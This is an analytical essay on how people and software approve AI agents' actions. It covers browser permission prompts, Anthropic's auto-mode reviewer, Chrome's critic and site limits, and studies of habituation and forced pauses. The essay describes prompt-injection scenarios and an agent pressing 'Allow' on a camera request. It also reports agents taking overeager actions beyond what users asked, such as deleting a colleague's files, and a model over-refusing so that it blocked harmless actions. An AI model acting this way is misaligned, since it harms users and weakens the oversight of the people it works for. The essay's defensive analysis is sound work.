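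Anthropic tested the reviewer with more information and with less. When it could also read Claude's messages and the earlier results, it did worse on a set of overeager actions. When it saw only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things that users had plainly requested. A user may have wanted a folder deleted, for example, and the reviewer can tell only from the user's own words.

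Even with those words, the reviewer missed 17% (about nine) of the 52 overeager actions, which all came from real sessions at Anthropic. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a much larger sample. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, asking Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't necessarily authorise overwriting the project's shared history. The set is small and Anthropic has since strengthened the reviewer, but checking actions against vague instructions will remain hard. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

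### When the agent writes its own explanation

Chrome keeps a website's reasons for a request out of the permission prompt, but agent developers often include an explanation written by the model making the request.

There is some reason to explain a permission request, since "run this script" or "read this mailbox" may make no sense to someone who has not followed the agent's work. Without an explanation, people would have to refuse useful steps or approve them blindly.

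Evidence from the web suggests that a requester's own words affect whether people grant permission. In *Permission Rationales in the Web Ecosystem*, Elbitar, Khodayari and colleagues (2025) started with 770,000 web addresses where Chrome users had seen permission prompts. They found about 3,600 distinct explanations that sites had written on their own pages, and compared them with Chrome's records of people's decisions. People granted more requests when the site gave an explanation, whatever its tone, and a positive tone was associated with an 18% increase. Showing the explanation in an overlay before or alongside the prompt was associated with a larger increase, of 41%.

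These are correlations, and sites that explain their requests may have better reasons for making them. The figures also don't show whether the extra grants were mistakes. But the explanations were associated with more grants even though they appeared outside the browser's prompt. Inside an approval prompt, a model's explanation can look like it comes from the harness.

An explanation from a mistaken or compromised agent can therefore mislead the person approving the request. The obvious remedy is to have ordinary software build the prompt from the action that will run. The software would take an email's recipients and attachments from the message itself, and would list what a permission grant allows. The agent's explanation could still appear, but in a separate area labelled as coming from the agent.

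*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) compares this with European rules for online payments. A customer who approves a payment must see the amount and the payee, and the approval code becomes invalid if either changes. The paper's own system similarly stores the proposed action, builds the prompt from it and then runs only the stored version.

The last step matters because an accurate prompt is no use if the action changes after approval. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten software frameworks for running agents. They could test this in eight, and in four of those, what ran could be changed after someone had approved it.

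Kodathala and colleagues also measured how much the source of the text mattered, using 15 language models as approvers instead of people. When the models read the agent's description, they caught 30% of the attacks. When they read a prompt built from the action, they caught 98%. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a leftover placeholder in the test material. Kodathala and colleagues caution that these results don't measure how people would behave. A busy person may skim details that a model reads in full, but the agent's description may have left those details out.

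### Checking an action without reading the page

Generating the prompt from the action itself would not protect the person comparing hotels, because the request to read their email already described the action accurately. They needed a safeguard that checked whether the request was justified before showing it to them.

Chrome's component for this is the User Alignment Critic. A Gemini model reads web pages and plans the agent's actions. The critic is a separate model that checks each proposed action against the user's stated goal and approves or vetoes it. According to Parker, the critic receives only metadata about the action, never the unfiltered text of a page, so instructions on a page cannot reach it directly.

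In the hotel example, the critic would receive the user's goal of comparing prices and the agent's proposal to open a mailbox. It would not receive the hotel's claim about a code, so little in its input would make email seem relevant. If it vetoed the action, it would send feedback to the planning model, which could try something else. After repeated vetoes, the planning model can hand control back to the user. The user might finish comparing hotels without seeing the mailbox request.

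The critic has this advantage because it receives less information, but that will sometimes lead it to the wrong answer. If a member price really did depend on a code in an email, the metadata would look the same, and the critic might veto a useful step. It could also approve a harmful action that fits the task. For example, sending report.csv to the auditor would appear to match the user's request unless the metadata showed where the file's contents came from.

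Chrome's second defence limits where the agent can go. For each task, the browser keeps what Google calls Agent Origin Sets, which are lists of the sites the agent may use. The design has two lists:

| List | What the agent may do there |
|---|---|
| Read-only | Read the content |
| Read-writable | Read the content, click and type |

When the planning model tries to add a site, a separate check determines whether the site is relevant to the task. Like the critic, this check receives no text from untrusted pages. The browser can also hide from the model any content that comes from a site on neither list, such as an advertisement embedded in a page. A web address can carry private information to an attacker, so the browser accepts an address written by the model only if the address is already known and public.

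For the hotel task, the lists would contain the three hotels' sites and perhaps a search engine. They would not include the mailbox, even if the user was logged in to it in another tab. To reach the mailbox, the agent would have to get past the relevance check, regardless of what it had read on the hotel's page.

In December 2025 Parker wrote that the version Chrome launched with tracked only the read-writable list. That fits what Roesner and Kohlbrenner found a few weeks later, when Gemini in Chrome still read frames embedded from other sites. They also point out that Google has not made clear how the browser decides what is relevant, or how well that decision would hold up against malicious input. In August 2026, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) described the critic and the site limits as two of the three main protections for Chrome's agent. The third is keeping the person involved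 through approval prompts and a visible log of the agent's work. Neither of Google's accounts reports how often these protections succeed.

Site limits help much less when the task involves the mailbox. An assistant that sorts email has to read and change messages on the mail provider's site, where a malicious newsletter arrives alongside the user's bank statements. Limits on actions are more useful for that assistant. If it could file and flag messages but not send any, an injected instruction to forward a statement would fail even if nobody noticed it.

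The invoice example requires a record of the agent's earlier actions. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which files the agent made from which data, without relying on the agent's account. Before each important action, the monitor compares the likely result with the user's restrictions. They tested it with two small open-weight models, each on 120 tasks with an attack and 120 without.

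| Model | Monitor | Attacks that caused a forbidden action | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Off | 52 of 120 | 104 of 120 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | On | 6 of 120 | 100 of 120 |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 58 of 120 | 110 of 120 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 7 of 120 | 106 of 120 |

The monitor did this without asking a person, but it needs a complete record of the agent's actions. When parts of the record were missing and the monitor blocked whatever it could not assess, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell to 77%. The monitor also depends on the user stating the restriction. If the user had written only "send the auditor a report", the monitor would have had no rule against including the full rows.

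### Whether a pause helps people notice

A delay may still help when the agent is at fault. If the prompt shows a mismatch, such as a request for full control of an account for a billing task, a person who has to wait may use the time to notice it.

Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse requests from an agent. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer made 12 decisions using one of four prompts.

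| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 66 of 120 | 110 of 120 | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 52 of 120 | 108 of 120 | 23.4 s |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 39 of 120 | 105 of 120 | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their result stated | 29 of 120 | 103 of 120 | 33.2 s |

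People who saw only a short description typically took 16 seconds to answer and still approved 55% of the unsafe requests. The usual half-second activation delay would have ended long before most of them answered. More time would not have helped much with many of these requests, because the screen did not show the facts that made them unsafe.

People took longer with the more informative prompts, but the extra time may not explain their better decisions. The last group decided faster than the group with the log and approved fewer unsafe requests, though that difference of ten requests could be due to chance, since each prompt had only 20 users. The drop from 66 to 29 is more convincing. No group had a forced pause with nothing else changed, so the experiment does not measure the effect of waiting by itself. The volunteers also knew that their job was to review requests, and people in the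 middle of other work may answer much faster.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested interruptions on people who had other work to do. Their 303 participants completed realistic tasks with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. Among people who saw only a fixed notice about risks, 8.6% noticed that something was wrong. Among those who got alerts that interrupted their work, 25% did. The benefit depended heavily on the task:

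| Task | Noticed a problem with a fixed notice | Noticed a problem with interrupting alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Cover letter | 6.3% | 40% |
| Web search | 9.8% | 50% |
| Travel planning | 7.9% | 15% |
| Email | 9.3% | 15% |

Only 60 people saw the interrupting alerts, so the figures for individual tasks are rough. Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to how hard it was to check the agent's work. A person can look over a letter or a search result quickly, but checking an itinerary or verifying that an email is genuine takes more effort, and many people did not manage it even after an alert.

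This is the best support for the counterargument, but it is weaker evidence for a pause than it appears, because the alerts also warned people about a risk, which an activation delay does not do. In the billing example, an interruption might well help if the prompt stated the mismatch, since the person could check it quickly. It would help much less with the hotel request, where the person would have to work out whether a price really depended on an email.

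Warnings also led some of the people who missed the attack to trust the agent more afterwards, because they took the warnings as a sign that the system was protecting them.

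## When the agent can press "Allow" itself

An agent that controls the mouse may answer a permission prompt before anyone has looked at the screen, in which case the warning doesn't help. Suppose a person asks an agent to get a refund for a broken kettle, and the shop's website requests camera access so that its staff can inspect the damage. The agent treats this as part of the job and presses "Allow", so the webcam comes on while the person is on a phone call.

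An activation delay would not prevent an agent from pressing "Allow" itself, because the delay is based on the time a person needs to react. An agent often needs more than half a second to process a screenshot and choose its next action, so the delay can pass without the agent deliberately waiting. If the button is still inactive, the agent can try again.

A ratio shows how much the delay tells the browser about a click on "Allow":

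R = P(click comes after the delay | the person wants to grant access) ÷ P(click comes after the delay | the person does not)

For people, the numerator of R is close to 1, because anyone who wants to grant access can press again. Huang and colleagues' double-click results for a half-second delay give an R of about 40, a rough figure because it depends on a single person's click.

For an agent, R is 1. Once it has decided to press "Allow", it will do so after the delay whether or not its user wants the shop to have camera access. An hour-long delay leaves R at 1, because software doesn't get bored or forget. The user might notice the request during that hour and stop it, but the agent's click would still not be evidence of what the user wanted.

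### What a user gesture shows

Browsers also treat clicks and keystrokes as a sign that a person wants something to happen. Under the usual test, described in MDN's *Transient activation*, a window counts as activated for a short time after someone presses a mouse button, lifts a finger from the screen or presses a key other than Escape or a browser shortcut. Moving the mouse or scrolling does not count, because people do both without meaning anything by it. Some features, such as opening a pop-up window, work only while the window is activated.

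Browser makers are starting to apply this test to permission prompts. *Chrome for Android tests gesture-only permission prompts to block notification popups* (Venkat, 2026) describes an experiment in which Chrome silences a site's requests until the person has clicked, tapped or typed on the page. W3C's *Web User Agents* (2026), a draft on what browsers and similar software owe their users, would require user activation before a page could request several permissions at once.

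A gesture such as a click used to show that someone was at the device and had just touched it. It never proved that they understood what they were approving, since the victims of the double-click attack made real gestures too. Browsers can ignore clicks that a page's own script generates, but a website usually can't distinguish a person's input from that of an agent operating the browser from outside.

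| Who supplies the click | What the click shows |
|---|---|
| A person who means to press the button | Someone is at the device and wants to press it |
| A person caught by a double-click attack | Someone is at the device |
| An agent doing what its user asked | Someone started the agent, and it judged the step useful |
| An agent following an injected instruction | Someone started the agent |

The W3C draft counts AI systems that act on websites for a person as user agents, alongside browsers. It doesn't settle whether a click by such a system counts as user activation, but it requires software that acts for a user to communicate clearly what it did and what the consequences are. An agent that turned on the webcam without telling anyone would break that rule. W3C has not endorsed the draft.

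Engineers had raised the problem the year before, at a meeting recorded in W3C's *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (2025). Alan Buxey pointed out that when a site asks for confirmation, an agent "can just click 'yes'". Victor Huang worried that the agent and the browser were merging, and proposed keeping them separate so that the browser could enforce fixed rules on the less predictable agent.

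### A tool that lets agents answer dialogs

superpowers-chrome is a tool for agents that operate Chrome. Since version 2.1.0, from May 2026, it has let them answer the browser's dialogs as well. Claude, in *superpowers-chrome v2.1.0*, explains that dialogs were the most common cause of failure when it automated real websites. If a page opened a message box while loading, every later action failed until a human closed the box. The tool's instructions used to warn agents not to trigger dialogs at all. The model wrote both the new feature and the announcement, at the request of a developer named Jesse.

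The agent can now read each dialog as text and choose an answer. The range is wide:

| Dialog | What accepting it can do |
|---|---|
| A message with only an "OK" button | Let the page continue |
| A warning about unsaved changes | Lose the changes |
| "Are you sure?" before deleting a project | Delete the project |
| A request for the camera, microphone, location, notifications or clipboard | Give the site access |
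| A list of USB, Bluetooth or other devices | Connect the site to a device |
| A basic sign-in box | Log in with a name and password |

The complaint about stalled pages is reasonable, but it doesn't fully justify letting the agent grant access. A stalled page needs an answer, and refusing camera access would usually unblock it as well as allowing access would. Refusal would be a problem only for tasks that need the camera. The tool leaves the choice to the agent, and Claude's announcement describes no step where a person confirms a grant, so the harness would have to add one.

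### Refusing access while an agent is working

Cursor's built-in browser took the opposite approach and always refused microphone access without showing a prompt, according to a November 2025 user report, *Cursor integrated browser does not grant microphone access*. The first reply treated this as a limitation to investigate. A later reply said the refusal was intentional, to limit what a prompt injection could do, and might change.

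This rule is simple, but it blocked the microphone even though the user had requested it by hand, so anyone building a web page with voice features would have to test the page in another browser.

Chrome has a narrower rule. In a November 2025 copy of its code, Chromium denies a page's permission requests while Chrome's own agent is operating the tab. The browser checks this before looking up the person's saved choices, so it should refuse camera access even to a site that normally has it. The rule was on by default in Chromium's code from October 2025. Google's help page for the agent does not mention the rule.

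The rule works because Chrome can detect when its own agent is in control, but it may not detect a separate program that moves the mouse. Developers who run their own agents can start the browser with an option that denies every permission, according to Chromium's documentation.

In the kettle example, Chrome would refuse camera access and the agent could report that the shop wants to see the damage. The person could then open the page and decide whether to allow it. Refusal doesn't require evidence that a person is present, because nobody gains access. It is a sensible default for cameras and microphones, which an agent doesn't need for comparing prices or filing receipts. But it can't protect a mailbox from an assistant that needs access to sort the mail.

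### Keeping the agent's input away from the dialog

If a task does need sensitive access, the software can prevent the agent from answering the prompt. Chrome does this by recording who controls each tab. In the July 2026 Chromium code, the agent and the user can't both control a tab at once. While a task waits for the user's answer, the browser rejects new actions from the agent. Normally the user can't click in the task's tabs either, and has to respond through the agent's own interface. If the user takes over the tab, the agent's actions fail until the user hands it back.

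Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* lists steps where the agent may ask the user to take over, including making the final payment, accepting terms of service and creating an account. OpenAI tells developers to require a similar handover for the last step of a password change and for bypassing a browser's security warning. But the user's original request can be enough for the agent to accept a browser's permission prompt itself.

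A handover is good evidence that a person pressed the final button, but not that they checked what the agent had done before then. Someone who takes over at the payment page may look at the total and miss that the agent ordered two kettles instead of one.

One approval can also cover later actions. Chrome keeps a list of sites where the person has allowed Google's agent to sign in automatically, so later sign-ins to those sites aren't evidence that anyone is at the computer.

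An agent that controls a whole desktop is harder to contain, because the harness's approval prompt may be on the same screen. The safest arrangement is to run the agent in a separate environment and show the prompt outside it. In OpenAI's sample code, the person types "yes" into the program that talks to the model, while the scripts run in an isolated environment without access to that program or its credentials.

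Once only a person can answer a prompt, the activation delay becomes useful again against stray clicks and keystrokes.

### What operating systems protect

Malicious programs could generate clicks long before agents existed, so operating systems already have some defences.

When a program requests administrator rights, Windows by default dims the screen and shows the request on a "secure desktop" that ordinary programs cannot reach, so an agent that moves the mouse on the normal desktop can't press "Yes". Windows also stops programs from sending input to windows that run with higher privileges. These protections cover requests for administrator rights, but not a browser's camera prompt, which appears on the normal desktop.

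On a Mac, a program can control other programs only if the user grants it Accessibility permission. An agent that operates the desktop needs this permission, so the setting can't block only the clicks the user doesn't want. Apple has sometimes required more than a click. In 2017, after a flaw let programs click through the prompt guarding saved passwords, Apple made the prompt ask for the user's password.

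Android does not let an ordinary app send taps to another app or to the system's permission dialogs, but an accessibility service can press buttons in other apps once the user has turned it on. Since Android 14, app developers have been able to restrict sensitive parts of the screen to services that declare themselves accessibility tools.

None of these systems can ignore all input generated by software, because that would shut out people who use voice control or switch devices. These tools also press buttons through software, but the people using them are present and may know exactly what they want. At the W3C meeting, Thomas Steiner raised a similar problem with letting websites mark content as sensitive, since an agent helping a disabled person might have to ignore the marks to complete the task.

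### Phones, security keys and fingerprints

An agent that controls only a person's computer can't answer a prompt sent to their phone, so an acceptance must come from someone with access to the phone. This doesn't work if the agent also operates the phone. The harness should still build the message from the action itself, or the prompt may mislead the person who reads it.

A security key is a small device, usually used to sign in to websites. The web standard for these keys distinguishes user presence, which a touch can establish, from user verification, which needs something like a fingerprint or a PIN. An agent can't touch a physical key, but most keys have no screen, so a person who expects to sign in to the shop's website may touch the key and approve something else.

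A fingerprint reader adds evidence about who is there, but many devices accept a PIN or password instead, which is much weaker evidence if the agent knows it. A participant in the W3C meeting who works on MCP said that some automated browsers ask people to put their master password in a settings file for the agent. Once the password is in that file, entering it correctly no longer shows that a person is present.

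| Remedy | Evidence of presence | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing the permission during agent sessions | None, and none needed | Nothing, since nobody grants access |
| A dialog that the agent's input cannot reach | Someone at the computer answered | Whether they read the request |
| A prompt on a separate phone | Someone with access to the phone answered | Whether they know why the agent needs access |
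| A touch on a security key | Someone touched the key | Which request they thought they were approving |
| A fingerprint, with no PIN allowed | An enrolled person touched the reader | Whether they understood or agreed with the request |

All of these checks can confirm that a person took part, but none would have helped the person comparing hotels in the previous section. That person believed the agent needed access to their mailbox and would have given a fingerprint just as willingly.

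Some devices can show people what they are approving. superpowers-chrome lets agents use the web pages that manage hardware wallets, small devices that hold the keys to someone's cryptocurrency. An agent can connect the wallet to a site, but a person still has to approve each payment. The wallet typically shows the payment on its own screen and waits for a button press, so the person can check the amount and recipient first.

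A sliding lens cover is a much cheaper way to give a webcam the same protection. The agent can still press "Allow", but the shop will see nothing until someone moves the cover. The cover doesn't block the microphone, and a person who slides it open for the kettle call may not know which other sites the agent has allowed to use the camera.

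## Repeated approvals and what a forced pause can add

If only a person can answer an approval prompt, the protection depends on that person reading it. Someone giving their sixtieth approval of the day has had time to see the prompt but may still press "Yes" without taking in the command. A designer could keep the button inactive for several seconds instead of half a second, in the hope that people will use the time to read.

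### One dangerous command per session

In August 2026 Anthropic published a test of how well people review an agent's commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no harm.

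The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic also ran the commands past the automatic reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode, which blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The software reviewer allowed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of them. In this test, having a person check everything the software allowed would have added very little.

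Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. The drop looks like habituation, but some of it may have another cause. The people who click fastest also get through the most prompts, so they may be overrepresented in the later figure. Anthropic also does not explain how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous command.

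Even at the start of a session, testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands, so a pause that completely reversed the effect of repetition would only raise blocking late in a session from 5% to 17%. To raise it further, the pause would have to make people read more carefully than they did at the start, or the prompt would have to make the danger easier to recognise.

### Approvals in everyday use

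Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. It takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people click reflexively. That rate alone is weak evidence, because most commands are routine and deserve approval. The rejected plans do show that users don't accept everything Claude proposes, but someone may reject a plan because they want a different approach rather than because they spotted a danger.

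Refusing a command can also create more work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that agents usually look for another route after a refusal, so pressing "No" may bring up another prompt. The software practitioners in that study said they gave up reviewing requests because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. Their repeated approvals may therefore reflect a need to keep working rather than growing trust in the agent.

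Many people avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules allowed any Python or Node script, which can do almost anything on the computer. About 62% of users had either turned on the mode that skips all prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts skipped.

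This has contributed to real damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to run without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` didn't show what the script would do. Because the reports cover only cases of harm, they don't show how often skipping prompts causes it.

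### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic tested its own product and used the results to justify making auto mode the default. The change began with individual and team subscriptions in August, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) now describes auto mode as the default on every plan. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own files at risk. A programmer looking at a command that would delete their own database might do much better than 13.6%.

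Anthropic found a similar pattern in real use. Among sessions its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm.

The software developer Simon Willison agreed that automatic review was better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he pointed out that the reviewer still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. Trajectory Labs, an outside company commissioned by Anthropic, made 720 attempts to hijack agents running in auto mode, and none succeeded against the three Claude models it tested. However, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest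 models even without auto mode, so there were very few attacks that only the reviewer could have stopped.

Willison described an attack that he thought no version of auto mode could stop. The instructions for a software package tell the agent to fetch model files before running the tests, but the program that fetches them is malicious and sends the user's data to an attacker. The command looks like an ordinary setup step, so a person who looked at it for ten seconds would probably approve it too. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

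Independent researchers have since found a much larger gap. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave programming agents tasks such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up files, and recorded every action sent to the automatic reviewers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The reviewers approved 54% to 93% of the actions that went beyond what the user was entitled to change.

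These actions were harder to judge than Anthropic's clearly dangerous commands. In one task, the user asked an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but didn't say whose. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approved. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read.

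Yang and colleagues then added the missing limits to the users' requests and gave the reviewers the same actions again:

| Reviewer | Excessive actions approved, original request | Excessive actions approved, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
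| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

A stronger model did not make up for the missing limits. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more with the stronger model. Claude Code missed far fewer, but only because the stronger model refused to answer whenever the harness prompted it to reason about an action, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. With the stronger model, Claude Code also blocked 134 of 224 harmless actions in another set of tasks, up from 23.

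The results suggest that people could still apply rules that only they know, which no reviewer can do. For example, the user may know that the files belong to a colleague, but can apply a rule about those files only if the prompt shows who owns them.

### What timed warnings have achieved

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies the delay on an agent's approval prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models how a tired reviewer's judgement might decline, but presents the results as a reason to run a study with people. The nearest evidence comes from studies of older security dialogs and of AI advice.

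*Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) tested several ways of making people look at the important part of a dialog. Mechanical Turk workers were asked to review online games, one of which appeared to need new software. The installation dialog gave the publisher as "Microsoft Corporation" for some people and "Miicr0s0ft Corporation" for others. A second experiment replaced this dialog with a request for permission to store a website cookie or, in the suspicious version, to access every file on the computer.

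Some dialogs drew a yellow highlight from the accept option to the publisher's name or the requested permission. Others made people wait five or ten seconds or retype the text before accepting, but people could cancel any of the dialogs immediately.

| Dialog | Addition | Accepted the suspicious request | Accepted the harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | None | 53 of 87 (61%) | 64 of 101 (63%) |
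| Installation | Highlight | 40 of 94 (43%) | 64 of 92 (70%) |
| Installation | Highlight and 5 s pause | 30 of 96 (31%) | 56 of 94 (60%) |
| Installation | Retyping | 31 of 96 (32%) | 50 of 84 (60%) |
| Permission | None | 41 of 81 (51%) | 47 of 82 (57%) |
| Permission | Highlight and 5 s pause | 10 of 37 (27%) | 13 of 36 (36%) |
| Permission | Highlight and 10 s pause | 7 of 37 (19%) | 8 of 34 (24%) |
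| Permission | Retyping | 2 of 28 (7%) | 7 of 30 (23%) |

The highlight and five-second pause together halved suspicious installations while barely affecting harmless ones. The second and third rows show roughly what the pause contributed. Adding it to the highlight cut suspicious installations by 11 percentage points and harmless ones by 10. Each group had fewer than 100 people, so either change could be due to chance, but the highlight may have helped people tell the two publishers apart while the pause discouraged them from installing anything.

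In the permission dialogs, doubling the pause from five seconds to ten also reduced approvals of harmless requests about as much as approvals of suspicious ones, and Bravo-Lillo and colleagues concluded that the extra time did not appear valuable. Refusing every request would protect an agent's user from dangerous commands, but it would also prevent the agent from doing any work.

These people saw the dialog only once. In a third experiment, the researchers wore down people's attention by asking them to answer the same dialog as many times as they could in five minutes. One line of text at first showed how many dialogs they had dismissed, but later changed to an instruction to press "No" instead of "Yes". The first time the instruction appeared, 14% of people with a plain dialog noticed it, as did 15% with high-contrast lettering. With the highlight and a pause, 59% noticed, and 73% did when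 they had to retype the text.

This is the best evidence that a pause can overcome habituation. The increase from 14% to 59% is much larger than the drop in Anthropic's test between fresh and tired reviewers. But the experiment didn't include a pause without the highlight, and the highlight always pointed to the line that mattered. Anyone who read that line knew what to do, whereas a programmer can read a whole shell command and not realise it is dangerous.

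The researchers reran this experiment in *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), with both few and many repetitions. With the plain dialog, the share of people who responded to the change fell to a third after more repetition. Designs with a delay still did better than the plain dialog, but repetition weakened some of them. It did not weaken the two designs that forced people to interact with the changing text. People can get used to waiting, but it is hard to copy out a name without looking at it.

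A harness could highlight the riskiest part of a command, such as the name of a production database, in the same way. But it would first have to find that part, and software that can do this reliably could often block the command instead. Highlighting is more useful when the software can identify what an action affects but not whether the user wants it, as with the colleague's files.

### Waiting for AI advice

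Studies of AI advice have tested longer waits. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed people pictures of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a replacement. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong a quarter of the time. Some people saw the advice and an explanation at once. Others had to wait 30 seconds, ask for the advice, or make their own choice before seeing it.

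When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to replace, 64% of people who saw its advice immediately followed it, compared with an average of 48% across the three more demanding designs. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between those three, but the 30-second wait alone might have done better or worse than the average. Even with the demanding designs, people picked the right ingredient only 27% of the time on these questions, compared with 49% for people who worked without any AI.

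The wait also comes at a different point than the pause on an approval prompt. Buçinca and colleagues expected people to use the 30 seconds to form their own answer before the AI could influence them. *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy* (Park, Barber and colleagues, 2019) also found a benefit from making people wait for an algorithm. An approval prompt shows the agent's proposal immediately, so the person spends the pause looking at an answer they already have. To copy the earlier design, a harness would have to ask the user which files they expected the agent to delete before showing them the agent's list.

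Waiting can also make people trust an AI more. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, gave 240 people writing and advice tasks with an assistant that took two, nine or 20 seconds to start answering. The two-second group rated the answers less thoughtful and less useful than the other groups did. Many people took a longer wait as a sign that the AI was deliberating. The delay did not measurably change how often people revised their prompts or copied the assistant's text.

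That assistant answered questions rather than asking for permission, and people may react differently to an inactive button. But a message such as "Checking this action..." during the pause could easily suggest that the software is making sure the command is safe. A countdown next to the name of the affected database would be less likely to mislead people.

### One hundred prompts a day

Suppose someone answers *n* prompts a day, each with a pause of *d* seconds, and would otherwise take *r* seconds to answer. The pause costs them time only if they would have answered before it ended:

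Extra waiting per day = *n* × max(0, *d* − *r*)

For 100 prompts a day, this gives:

| Pause | Longest possible extra wait | Extra wait for someone who would answer after 1 second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 50 seconds | None |
| 3 seconds | 5 minutes | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 16 minutes 40 seconds | 15 minutes |

The half-second browser delay is barely an inconvenience, and someone who already reads each prompt for 15 seconds would not notice even the longest pause. Forced pauses mostly slow down people who answer quickly, including those who recognise a routine command at a glance. These people may not use the pause to read. Someone running several agents, for example, can switch to another window and come back when the button works.

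Careful reading takes far longer than the pause. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people took a median of 33 seconds to decide on the most informative prompt, so a hundred such decisions would take 55 minutes. They also found that prompt more tiring, scoring it 43 on a standard workload questionnaire, compared with 27 for a short description.

A pause can also drive people to switch prompts off. Suppose people block a share *b* of dangerous commands without a pause and a larger share *a* with one. If people who switch prompts off block nothing, the benefit disappears once the proportion who do so because of the pause reaches:

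1 − *b* ÷ *a*

If *b* is 14%, roughly the figure in Anthropic's test, a pause that raised blocking to 20% would do more harm than good once more than 30% of users turned prompts off because of it. If the pause raised blocking to 59%, as the highlight and pause did in the repeated-dialog experiment, about three-quarters of users could turn prompts off before the benefit was gone. The 59% figure is optimistic for shell commands, and many Claude Code users had turned prompts off even without a long pause.

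### Asking less often

The other way to save people's attention is to show fewer prompts. In auto mode, Claude Code normally asks for manual approval only after the reviewer has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session, though Claude can also ask the user about a single blocked action.

Fewer prompts may not make people more careful with the ones that remain. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of errands. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the user's request, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group reviewed every action. In another, a model allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, to the participant. A third group set standing rules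 to allow, ask about or block four kinds of action, such as spending money.

| Method | Average prompts | Average time spent | Excessive actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18 | 142 s | 60% |
| Model review first | 10 | 120 s | 54% |
| Standing rules | 10.9 | 129 s, including setup | 40% |

The first two groups saw prompts for the same seven excessive actions. The people with fewer prompts spent longer on each one, about 12 seconds instead of eight, but didn't block more of the excessive actions. Eighteen prompts in a few minutes may be too few to tire anyone, so the study doesn't rule out that fewer prompts would help over a full working day. It suggests that people often approve an excessive action because it looks helpful. In the group asked to approve every action, 30 of 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked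 it to.

Standing rules did worst, mainly because people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Most decisions therefore came back to them as prompts, and they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they saw. Yan assigned some later participants only to this group, so the comparison is not fully randomized.

Approving a plan replaces many small decisions with one larger one. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes how Devin, a programming agent, asks the user to approve a plan at the start and review the finished code at the end. The user can judge the plan while they still remember what they wanted. In Anthropic's figures, people appear to push back on plans much more often than on commands.

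However, an agent may not follow its plan. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that experienced developers treat the plan as a "faithful proxy" for the agent's later actions. Someone might approve a sensible plan to compare three hotels, but the agent could then read an injected instruction and open their mailbox. The harness therefore still has to check each action against the approved plan.

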